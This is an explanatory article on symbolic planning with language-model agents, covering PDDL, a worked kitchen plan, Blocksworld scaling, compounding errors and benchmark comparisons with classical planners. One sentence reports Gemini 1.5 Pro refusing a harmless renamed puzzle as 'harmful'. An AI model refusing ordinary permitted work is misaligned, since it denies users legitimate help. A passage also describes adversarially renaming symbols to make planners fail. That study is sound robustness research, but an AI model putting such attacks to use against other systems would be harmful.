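# Language-model agents and long-horizon symbolic planning

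## Objects, predicates, preconditions and plans

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a desired one. Symbolic planning describes each situation by named objects and true-or-false statements about them, such as "the apple is in the fridge", and leaves out measurements such as distances and joint angles. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built an early symbolic planner, STRIPS, at SRI International in 1971, and most later planning languages descend from its notation. Since about 2022, researchers have also given such tasks to language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions in an environment. The model may take only text as input, or it may be a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text.

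The tasks are mostly household chores in a simulator and puzzles with blocks. The horizon of a task is the number of actions needed to reach its goal. Tasks with long horizons are hard because most actions are possible only at certain moments, and a careless early action can rule out a later one.

### A kitchen in symbols

An example kitchen has a closed fridge with an apple inside, a closed microwave, a bowl on the counter and a robot with one gripper. The robot should put the apple in the microwave and leave both doors closed.

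The objects are apple, bowl, fridge and microwave. A predicate is a named property of an object, or a relation between objects, that is true or false. Six are enough here: inside(x, c), on-counter(x), holding(x), open(c), closed(c) and handempty, where x stands for the apple or the bowl and c for the fridge or the microwave. A predicate with particular objects in it is a fact, for example inside(apple, fridge). A state is the set of facts that are true, so the kitchen starts in

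s₀ = {inside(apple, fridge), on-counter(bowl), closed(fridge), closed(microwave), handempty}

These objects and predicates allow thirteen facts, and s₀ lists five. The other eight are false, because planners treat every unlisted fact as false. This is the closed-world assumption, which is part of the standard definition of a state, for example in *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026). It means that whoever writes a task doesn't have to state that the bowl is not in the fridge, the apple is not on the counter and so on.

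Treating every unlisted fact as false is safe only if the list is complete. A robot facing a closed fridge cannot see the apple inside. If it listed only what its camera shows, inside(apple, fridge) would be missing, and a planner would treat it as false. Under partial observability, when an agent cannot see some facts from where it is, it has to distinguish "false" from "not yet seen".

### Actions and their rules

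The standard notation for planning problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains that a PDDL description has two parts. The domain file defines the types of objects, the predicates and the actions. The task file names the actual objects, the starting state and the goal. A classical planner is a search program that takes both files and returns a valid plan if it finds one.

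Here is the action of taking something out of a container. Names with a question mark are variables.

```
(:action take
  :parameters (?x - item ?c - container)
  :precondition (and (inside ?x ?c) (open ?c) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (inside ?x ?c))
               (not (handempty))))
```

A precondition is a fact that must hold before the robot can carry out the action. An effect is a fact that the action makes true or false. The kitchen needs six actions, and the table of their preconditions and effects is its action model.

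| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| open(c) | closed(c), handempty | open(c) | closed(c) |
| close(c) | open(c) | closed(c) | open(c) |
| take(x, c) | inside(x, c), open(c), handempty | holding(x) | inside(x, c), handempty |
| put-in(x, c) | holding(x), open(c) | inside(x, c), handempty | holding(x) |
| pick-up(x) | on-counter(x), handempty | holding(x) | on-counter(x), handempty |
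| put-down(x) | holding(x) | on-counter(x), handempty | holding(x) |

The rule that opening a door requires a free gripper comes from *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025), a test that includes a PDDL domain for a household simulator. In that domain, the robot can open a container only if it holds nothing, and can place an object inside only if the container is open.

Write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, add(a) for the facts it makes true and del(a) for the facts it makes false. Two rules then settle everything that can happen. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, state them in this form:

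- a is applicable in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, that is, if every precondition is among the true facts.
- The next state is (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a): remove the deleted facts, then put in the added ones.

An attempt to carry out an action that is not applicable is a precondition violation.

The second rule carries over every fact that the action does not mention. For example, nobody has to write down that the bowl stays on the counter when the fridge is opened. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) recounts that early logical approaches had serious difficulty describing what an action leaves unchanged, which is known as the frame problem. Under this rule, however, indirect effects need explicit treatment. If the robot could put the apple in the bowl and the bowl in the fridge, inside(apple, fridge) would become true only if the action model provided for it.

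The subset test checks only that required facts are present, so the kitchen has a predicate closed(c) as well as open(c). PDDL also allows negative preconditions such as (not (open ?c)), which Merler and colleagues use. The planner then checks that the fact is absent.

### A plan worked by hand

The goal is also a set of facts: {inside(apple, microwave), closed(microwave), closed(fridge)}. Where the bowl ends up does not matter. A sequence of six actions reaches the goal from s₀.

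| Step | Action | Removed from the state | Added to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open(fridge) | closed(fridge) | open(fridge) |
| 2 | open(microwave) | closed(microwave) | open(microwave) |
| 3 | take(apple, fridge) | inside(apple, fridge), handempty | holding(apple) |
| 4 | put-in(apple, microwave) | holding(apple) | inside(apple, microwave), handempty |
| 5 | close(microwave) | open(microwave) | closed(microwave) |
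| 6 | close(fridge) | open(fridge) | closed(fridge) |

The robot has to open the microwave door (step 2) before it picks up the apple (step 3), because holding the apple leaves it no free gripper for the door. Otherwise, it would have to put the apple down, open the door and pick the apple up again. Six of the 720 possible orders of these six actions work.

If the plan omits step 1, the robot opens the microwave and tries take(apple, fridge), but the action is not applicable because open(fridge) is not in the state. If the robot carries on, put-in(apple, microwave) also fails because the robot is not holding the apple, and close(fridge) fails because the fridge was never open.

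Alternatively, suppose the plan keeps all six steps but has pick-up(bowl) inserted after step 2. That action is applicable, but it fills the gripper and removes handempty from the state, so the precondition of the next action, take(apple, fridge), fails. In this case, adding put-down(bowl) before take(apple, fridge) would fix the plan.

The consequences of violating a precondition depend on the test. Corrêa and colleagues pass each finished plan to VAL, a plan checker, and a single inapplicable action makes the whole plan invalid. In the household simulators that Albinhassan and colleagues used, a failed action leaves the scene unchanged and returns a short error message, so an agent that acts step by step loses a turn but can try something else.

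A plan can also obey every rule without reaching the goal. Suppose the robot opens both doors, picks up the bowl, puts it in the microwave and closes both doors. Each of the six actions is applicable when the robot takes it, so the plan is executable, but the apple is still in the fridge at the end. A valid plan must be executable and end in a state that contains every goal fact. An agent can therefore score high on executable plans and low on goals reached.

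### Two meanings of "grounding"

Planning papers use "grounding" for two unrelated operations. One, more plainly called "filling in", replaces the variables in a predicate or action with object names, so that inside(x, c) becomes inside(apple, microwave). *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines a fact as the result of this step. A program can fill in the names from a list without observing the kitchen, and the result may well be false, as inside(apple, microwave) is at the start.

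The other operation is symbol grounding, which links predicates and object names to what is observed. Examples are deciding from a camera image whether the fridge door is open, or which of the round red things is the one called apple. Merler and colleagues use "grounding" for both operations. They describe (holding ?m) as "grounded" when it becomes (holding bowl), and they also say a VLM grounds (holding bowl) when it answers "Is the agent holding a bowl?" from an image.

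Replacing an action's variables with object names is exact, but symbol grounding, which links those names to physical objects, can go wrong. Even a perfect planner cannot correct this error. If a kitchen has two apples and a robot links the name in its plan to the wrong one, it will carry out a flawless plan on the wrong apple.

### How relations multiply

The kitchen has thirteen possible facts and sixteen filled-in actions. Three of the actions are applicable at the start: opening either door and picking up the bowl. The numbers of facts and actions grow quickly with the number of objects, and Blocksworld, the oldest standard puzzle in the field, illustrates this growth. In Blocksworld, a gripper moves blocks one at a time between a table and the tops of other blocks until they form the required towers.

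The standard version has four actions. Pick-up lifts a block from the table and put-down places it on the table, while unstack lifts a block off another block and stack places it on another block. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) explains that lifting from the table and lifting from a block have to be separate actions because plain STRIPS notation does not allow an "or" in a precondition. The predicates are on(x, y), ontable(x), clear(x), holding(x) and handempty, where clear(x) means that block x has nothing on top.

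With n blocks, the facts add up as follows:

- on(x, y): n choices for the upper block and n − 1 for the lower one, which gives n(n − 1).
- ontable, clear and holding: n each, so 3n.
- handempty: 1.

The total is n² − n + 3n + 1 = n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)².

With n blocks, pick-up and put-down each contribute n actions because they take one block. Stack and unstack each contribute n(n − 1) because they take two different blocks. The total is 2n + 2n(n − 1) = 2n² actions.

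| Blocks | Possible facts, (n + 1)² | Filled-in actions, 2n² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 50 |
| 477 | 228,484 | 455,058 |

Corrêa and colleagues used tasks with up to 477 blocks. A task of that size has about 95 times as many blocks as a five-block task, but more than 6,000 times as many facts and 9,000 times as many actions. These counts grow roughly with the square of the number of blocks because they include relations between two blocks. A relation among three blocks would make them grow with the cube.

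The counts leave out a block standing on itself. *STRIPS Action Discovery* (2020) fills in every combination of objects, including those that repeat an object, which gives 41 facts and 60 actions for five blocks. The choice of predicates also affects the counts. Merler and colleagues use a version of Blocksworld with a single action, moving a block to a column, so five blocks and five columns give only 25 filled-in actions. Such counts are a common measure of task size because, as *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) notes, planners have usually filled in all variables before they start to search.

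Only a small fraction of these facts are true at any one time, and an even smaller fraction of the actions are applicable. When the gripper is empty, each block stands on exactly one thing, at most n blocks are clear, and handempty holds, so a state contains at most 2n + 1 facts. For 477 blocks, that is 955 out of 228,484. An empty gripper can lift only the top block of a tower, and a gripper holding a block can only put it on the table or on top of a tower, so at most n of the 2n² actions are applicable. With 477 blocks, an agent choosing among the filled-in actions at random would have at most a 1 in 954 chance of picking an applicable one.

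A planner given the full state computes all this exactly, but an agent that has to read the facts from images can misread any of them.

### How errors multiply

State tracking means keeping a correct record of which facts hold after each action. Suppose an agent does this correctly at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single error makes the plan fail. It then completes an n-step plan with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, it completes the six-step kitchen plan about 94% of the time and a hundred-step plan about 37% of the time.

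In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) invert the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of success drops below some level s. The answer is about ln s / ln p steps, where p is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, hardly visible on a test of single steps, makes the manageable task ten times as long.

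The formula is only a rough guide, partly because a model's accuracy can fall as it works through a task. In the same work, from September 2025, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning, only looking up each number and adding it. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far higher than the model's error rate at the start, so its accuracy must have fallen during the task.

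Part of the drop occurred because the conversation grew longer. To find what caused the rest, the experimenters inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more they inserted, the more new mistakes the models made, so one error makes the next more likely. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 such steps in a single turn.

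Steps also differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors in the words a model generates are concentrated at a small share of decisive points, and that an average error rate is therefore misleading. The same is true of steps in the kitchen. Closing the fridge at the end is easy, but opening the microwave before reaching for the apple takes foresight. A longer plan is much riskier only if it contains more steps that require foresight.

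Finally, an agent can notice an error and repair it, which the formula rules out. Albinhassan and colleagues tested agents in VirtualHome, a household simulator. Qwen3.5-27B, choosing actions directly from images, had an action fail in 29% of its episodes and still completed the task in 38% of those. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B had an action fail in 64.5% of episodes and recovered in 5.4% of those; about three times in four it immediately repeated the failed action. Both models received an error message when an action failed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of work on agents, finds that models correct errors better with an external check than when they review their own work unaided.

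Agents can leave evidence of an error unused for a long time. In November 2026, Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes, and the tasks were mostly web research questions. Still, the results suggest that many long-horizon failures were avoidable after the first error.

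### What a test gives and what it withholds

A classical planner needs the objects, the predicates, the action model, the state and the goal as input. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) defines a planning task by exactly these five elements. A test for a language-model agent may include all of them or leave some out for the agent to supply.

| | In the kitchen | Work for the agent if the test withholds it |
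|---|---|---|
| Objects | apple, bowl, fridge, microwave | Find out what is in the room |
| Predicates | inside, open, holding and the others | Decide which properties and relations matter |
| Action model | the preconditions and effects of the six actions | Guess or learn, for instance, that opening a door takes a free gripper |
| Current state | the five facts of s₀, then their updates | Look, and keep track of every change |
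| Formal goal | inside(apple, microwave) and both doors closed | Turn "put the apple in the microwave and shut the doors" into facts |

Corrêa and colleagues give the model the objects, their state, the predicates, the action model and the goal, all in PDDL. Albinhassan and colleagues' system receives the predicates, the action model and the goal, and has to identify the relevant objects and their state from images. The models they compare it with choose each action directly from the current image and also have to work out the effects of actions. A test can give one of the five only in part. In Merler and colleagues' household tasks, for example, the agent receives the facts about objects out of view and has to get the facts about visible objects from the image.

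## Planning from a complete symbolic description

If a test supplies all five elements of a planning task, the agent only has to find a plan. Classical planners have done this for decades. Early language models did it so badly that a group of planning researchers concluded that language models could not plan at all.

### The belief that language models cannot plan

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built the best-known test, *PlanBench* (2022). They have since tested new models mostly on one part of it, a set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Early models struggled even with these small problems. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), neither GPT-3 nor InstructGPT solved any five-block problem.

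A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, changes the names in the same kind of problem, so that "pick up" becomes "attack", for example, but keeps the preconditions and effects. Both versions are equally easy for a classical planner because it only compares symbols. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported results for ten models. The best of them, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems without a worked example, but only 0.8% of the renamed ones. No model reached 5% on the renamed set, and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer on the grounds that doing so would be harmful. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when the prompt included a dictionary for translating the new names back to the ordinary ones. The researchers concluded that these models retrieve something resembling a plan from their training text instead of working out what each action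 changes.

Kambhampati's group still saw a use for the models. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes that a model generate plans and an external checker accept or reject them. Because the checker accepts only valid plans, the system never returns a wrong plan, though it may return none. Valmeekam and colleagues report that such a loop solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems.

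The same 2024 paper contains the first sign of a change. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. It solved only 23.6% of larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 actions. The tests also included 100 problems made impossible by an added goal. The model correctly labelled 27 of them as impossible but gave a full plan for 54. In February 2025, *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* still called the twenty models it tested "poor planners" and recommended using dedicated planners instead.

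### A test at competition size

Corrêa and colleagues posted their study in November 2025 and extended it to newer models in 2026. It uses eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition's Learning Track, a contest for planners that learn from example tasks. The researchers generated 45 new tasks for each domain, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training, and drew the task sizes from the same ranges as the competition. The tasks are far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 470 passengers in Miconic, a lift domain.

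Each prompt contained the domain file, the task file, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist with a reminder that every action must be applicable when it is executed. The model had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. The validator VAL checked each plan. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA, a planner that Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal published in 2010, stopped at the first plan it found, since any valid plan counted.

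| Model or planner | Type | Tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | language model | 245 |
| Scorpion Maidu | classical planner | 234 |
| DecStar | classical planner | 227 |
| GPT-5 | language model | 205 |
| LAMA | classical planner | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | language model | 157 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | language model | 155 |
| GPT-4.1 | language model | 20 |

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, solved ten times as many tasks as GPT-4.1, released that April. Unlike GPT-4.1, GPT-5 reasons in writing before it answers, which probably explains much of the gap, although the models also differ in other ways.

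Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is 11 tasks, or three percentage points. Each task was attempted only once, and a language model can answer the same prompt differently on another run, so the order of the top two could easily change. Still, the result is far better than language models' performance on Mystery Blocksworld would have suggested.

### Where models lead and where they trail

GPT-5 and LAMA have almost the same total but very different strengths.

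| Domain | What the plan has to do | LAMA, of 45 | GPT-5, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Collect spanners on the way to a gate and tighten nuts there | 15 | 45 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 18 | 38 |
| Floortile | Paint floor tiles in a pattern with several robots | 10 | 10 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto their target squares | 21 | 15 |
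| Blocksworld | Rebuild towers of blocks | 28 | 21 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors by lift | 45 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples, take images and send data with planetary rovers | 34 | 14 |

GPT-5 tied with the planner LAMA overall only because it solved more tasks in Spanner and Childsnack. In the other six domains combined, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat LAMA in Spanner and Childsnack but trailed it in the other six. LAMA could therefore have finished well ahead on a benchmark with a different mix of domains.

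The Spanner domain shows how a task can be easy for a person and hard for a planner. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker who walks along a one-way path to the gate, where each spanner on the path can tighten only one nut. A worker who walks past too many spanners cannot go back for them and has reached a dead end, a state from which no plan leads to the goal. A person who understands this picks up every spanner on the way. LAMA, however, guides its search partly by estimates that ignore what actions make false. These estimates treat a used spanner as still usable, so one spanner seems enough for all the nuts, and the estimates do little to steer the search toward collecting more before it is too late.

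In the Rovers domain, the action for sampling soil has five preconditions, as printed in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). The rover must be at the right place, a soil sample must be there, the rover must have soil-analysis equipment, and the storage unit must belong to that rover and be empty. Sampling then fills the unit and removes the sample from the ground. With as many as 29 rovers, a planner has to assign each job to a suitable rover and track what each one is carrying. In Sokoban, the robot can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the task unsolvable, and no simple routine prevents this.

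### How much repetition explains

Many of these tasks become easy once the solver knows a routine. In Blocksworld, it can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. If n blocks start in k towers, n − k of them stand on another block, and each of those takes two actions to remove (unstack, put-down). If the goal has m towers, n − m blocks have to go on top of another block, at two actions each (pick-up, stack). The plan has

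2(n − k) + 2(n − m) ≤ 4(n − 1)

actions, which is at most 1,904 for the largest task, with its 477 blocks. The solver never has to search among alternatives. It only has to work out from an unordered list of facts which block is on which, and then write the plan down without a slip.

*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) offers evidence that other domains in the benchmark are similar. A trained policy that took the action it rated best, with no search, solved all the competition's test tasks in Blocksworld, Miconic and Spanner. The paper also notes that the competition's designers made the tasks large to strain general-purpose planners, which must search each task from scratch. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one program per domain, intended to solve every task in that domain. For 10 of 13 domains,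 the first version solved all six small tasks set aside for debugging.

A planner that follows a known routine doesn't need to search for a plan, but it still has to track the state at each step. Miconic has a simple routine, which is to fetch each passenger and deliver them. LAMA solved all 45 Miconic tasks, but GPT-5 failed ten. LAMA's longest Miconic plan has 1,438 steps, which gives a model many chances to make a mistake. However, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) points out that long plans can repeat a simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans may involve goals that interfere with each other. That paper found weaker results for older models acting step by step.

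Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, varied this interference deliberately. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks in which every goal block starts in a separate tower. The best strategy is to uncover each goal block and add it to the new tower. The shortest plan then has

Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(g − 1)

actions, where depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b and g is the number of goal blocks. LAMA, with a limit of 60 seconds, stopped coping at about 25 goal blocks. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100. It used about 47 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning per step of the shortest plan, whatever the size of the task, as one would expect if it was working through a routine one step at a time.

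The experimenters then put two goal blocks in each tower so that the model could no longer deal with the towers separately. Gemini 3 Pro still solved about 58% of the tasks, but the share it solved with the fewest possible actions fell from 21% to 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that it switched to a cruder method when the efficient one no longer applied.

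Repetition therefore explains much of the models' advantage over planners, particularly in Spanner, but a model still has to find a suitable routine and apply it correctly hundreds of times.

### Disguised names

Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the PDDL files with a random string to test how much the models depend on familiar words. In the kitchen example, take(apple, fridge) might become q7x(m2, v9). This changes neither the rules nor the planners' results.

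| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | −6% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |

All four models solve fewer tasks when random strings replace the names, so meaningful names do help them, but none drops as sharply as the 2024 models did on Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total fell only slightly because gains in some domains partly offset losses in others. With random strings, it solved more tasks in Blocksworld (28 instead of 21) and Spanner (39 instead of 30), but fewer in Miconic (9 instead of 23) and Childsnack (25 instead of 38). Some of these differences are probably due to chance. It also needed many more reasoning tokens for the tasks with random strings.

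One objection is that models may recognise Blocksworld even with random names. It appears in many textbooks, and renaming doesn't change its four actions or their characteristic pattern of preconditions. A model that recognised the pattern could apply a routine from its training data, and the test would again measure memory.

However, the models never recognised four of the eight disguised domains. These four contain 180 tasks in total, as do the four that models sometimes recognised. Even if Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every task in the sometimes-recognised domains, at least 51 of its 231 solutions came from the others, and recognition cannot explain those. A model might still use a vague resemblance to something familiar without being able to name it, but that would be close to ordinary reasoning by analogy.

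Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly by rewriting it as a problem about moving nodes in a graph, with no mention of blocks, towers or a table. Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans, but it began to fail on tasks with around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently above 150.

Misleading names impair a language model's planning more than meaningless ones do. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to rename the symbols in three easy tasks, rewarding it when another model then failed to plan. One task is to pick up a key and unlock a door. DeepSeek-R1 solved it 83% of the time with the ordinary names, 73% with random English words and 14% with the invented names. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 93%, 57% and 16%. The researchers used a symbolic solver to confirm that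 every renamed task was still solvable.

Obadinma and Zhu also asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the invented names back into sensible ones. It recovered the meaning of most of them, and it planned well when given the tasks again in its own translation. So the model could work out what the names stood for, but often failed to do so while planning. Both models worked from descriptions in ordinary English. They date from the first half of 2025, so the experiment may overstate the problem for newer models, but it does show that random strings are a fairly mild way to disguise a task.

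### Long plans and shortest plans

The models in Corrêa and colleagues' study produced many valid plans of more than 500 steps, and one of 1,729 steps. If the error rate per step were constant, a model would need a 99.96% chance of getting each step right to have an even chance of completing 1,729 steps without error. These plans are only the successes, and the same models failed on other tasks, some much shorter.

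Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer among the strongest models. The most comparable test of newer models uses a sliding puzzle and explains the rules in plain words instead of PDDL. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, gave seven models 320 four-by-four boards with numbered tiles, one blank space and up to three blocked cells. Each model attempted every board three times, without tools, and had to return the complete list of moves in a single answer. Each board's shortest solution had 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves.

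OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every board on every attempt. They did the same on 80 further boards that needed 50 or 60 moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, solved 83.5% of the main set. Of its 158 failures, 142 were executable plans, meaning every move was legal, that did not end at the goal, and 16 contained an illegal move.

Cheng and Ling chose boards on which at least one shortest solution brings a tile closer to its place with every move. The test therefore excludes the many sliding puzzles in which the player must first move a tile away from its place. Its horizons are also far shorter than the longest in the PDDL tasks. On these boards, the strongest models of October 2026 made no errors in 1,200 attempts each.

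However, their plans were longer than necessary. The prompt was to find a shortest solution, and Astra found one in 26.7% of its attempts on the main set, where its plans averaged 8 extra moves. On the boards that needed 50 or 60 moves, its plans averaged 71 extra moves.

No language model can guarantee that it will find a plan when one exists, or that its plan is the shortest. VAL can confirm that a finished plan is valid, but not that it is the shortest. Some classical planners guarantee a shortest plan whenever a plan exists. They use A*, a search method that always expands the state with the lowest total of actions taken so far plus estimated actions remaining. If the estimate is never too high, any plan A* returns is a shortest one.

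### What a plan costs

Corrêa and colleagues gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 720 prompts each, one for each ordinary and each disguised task. GPT-5 cost about $100 to run, or roughly 14 cents a prompt, and DeepSeek R1 cost about $9. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues had paid 42 cents per problem to run o1-preview on puzzles with at most five blocks. The planner Fast Downward solved those puzzles on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

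LAMA and DeepSeek R1 differ far more in hardware than in price. LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that it needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

For this reason, Jendrik Seipp, who co-wrote the study, wrote in the abstract of a talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice". The alternative is to have the model write one program for each domain and then run that program on every task in that domain. In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o, by then an old model, at an average cost of $1.82 per domain. The programs solved new tasks in about half a second each. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning in the LLM Era* that the field is moving in this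 direction because such planners are more reliable and use fewer resources.

Newer models are good at writing programs that solve planning problems. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026) covers robot tasks that combine symbolic choices with physical movement. Programs by GPT-6 Astra beat the planning baseline in 15 of 16 environments, those by Opus 5 in 12, and those by GPT-5.6 Sol in 9.

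A program can also come with the guarantee that a model's own plan lacks. In LeanPlan, GPT-5.6 Sol writes the estimate that A* needs for a domain, together with a proof that the estimate is never too high. Lean, a proof checker, verifies the proof. For Spanner, the estimate is

L + max(0, L − C) + D

where L is the number of loose nuts, C the number of usable spanners that the worker carries and D the distance to the gate. Every loose nut needs its own tightening action, every missing spanner its own pick-up and every stretch of path its own move, so no plan can take fewer actions than this. If the spanners in hand and those still ahead are too few for the loose nuts, the program abandons that line of search, which avoids the dead ends that trap LAMA.

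Pereira and colleagues tested the system on 900 tasks from the 2023 competition, this time requiring a shortest plan. LeanPlan solved 281 of them, and Scorpion, a leading planner for finding shortest plans, solved 221. On 270 tasks from three domains that had never been public, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51.

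## Checking every action against hidden rules

People usually describe an agent's task in ordinary language rather than PDDL, and the agent often works on it step by step instead of handing over a finished plan. In October 2026, a team based mainly at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center tested language models this way in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. The model reads its task in plain English. A PDDL version that it never sees determines whether each action is applicable and whether the final state satisfies the goal.

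Only the notation is hidden from the model. The English text describes every action's requirements and effects, so the model has, or can look up, all five elements of the planning task.

Checking each action reveals more than a success rate does. An agent can reach its goal by taking a forbidden step, fail because of a single mistake, or use up all its time on an unreachable goal.

### A task with two servers

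The researchers devised two of the five domains themselves, so these are unlikely to appear in the models' training data. One of them, LoadBalancing, involves distributing web traffic among servers. In its first task, there are two servers, each of which can handle up to three units of traffic, called buckets. Bucket 1 is on server 1, bucket 2 is on server 2 and bucket 3 is on neither. The goal is to put all three buckets on server 1 and switch off server 2.

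A bucket can go to a server only if it is unassigned and the server is on, has room, runs the right service and is in the right region. A server can be switched off only if it has no buckets. The shortest plan has four actions.

| Step | Action | Why it is applicable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove bucket 2 from server 2 | Bucket 2 is there |
| 2 | Assign bucket 2 to server 1 | Bucket 2 is free, and server 1 has one bucket |
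| 3 | Assign bucket 3 to server 1 | Bucket 3 is free, and server 1 has two buckets |
| 4 | Switch off server 2 | It has been empty since step 1 |

An agent that starts by switching off server 2 violates a precondition because bucket 2 is still on it.

The other new domain, Hospital, involves assigning patients to beds, and every transfer or discharge leaves a dirty bed that someone must clean. The remaining three are standard: Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms) and Logistics (trucks and an aeroplane deliver packages). In these three, the researchers replaced the object names with random strings but kept the action names. GPT-5 translated the PDDL into English, and the researchers checked the result by hand.

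### Planning ahead and acting

When planning ahead, a model receives the whole description and returns either a complete plan or the word UNSOLVABLE. VAL then checks the plan.

An agent starts with only a short instruction and nine tools. Seven of the tools only return information, such as an overview of the task, the rules for each action or the current state. The eighth carries out one action. The ninth ends the episode with the agent's claim that the goal is reached or that the task is impossible. After a successful action, the agent gets only a confirmation, so it has to work out the new state itself or request it.

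An inapplicable action ends the episode immediately. The researchers chose this rule because such an action could be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible in a real system. VAL applies the same standard to plans written in advance. A call that names a non-existent object, by contrast, only returns an error message.

Every call counts against a budget that the agent doesn't know. For a solvable task whose shortest plan has L actions, the budget is max(20, 3L) calls. For an impossible task, it is 40 calls.

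### Why acting should never do worse

The researchers prove that acting can always do at least as well as planning ahead. Take any system P that plans ahead, and build an acting agent from it as follows:

1. The agent makes four calls to get the overview, the objects, the rules and the current state. Together these contain everything in the written description.
2. It runs P on this information without making any further calls, and gets either a plan of n actions or the answer UNSOLVABLE.
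3. It carries out the n actions in order and claims success, or it declares the task impossible.

The simulator is deterministic, and it starts in the same state and applies the same rules as VAL. So if P's plan is valid, the agent can take every action in it and finish in a state that satisfies the goal. If P correctly answers UNSOLVABLE, the agent is also correct. If P fails, it scores zero, so the agent cannot score lower.

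The agent needs 4 + n + 1 calls to carry out a plan of n actions, and this total must fit within the call budget. The shortest plan for the longest task has 63 actions, so it needs 68 of the 189 calls allowed. Every successful plan that the models wrote in advance would have fit within the budget.

So if a model does worse when acting than when planning ahead, the cause must be how the agent's design presents the task to the model, what the agent looks up, or when it commits to an action, rather than the task itself.

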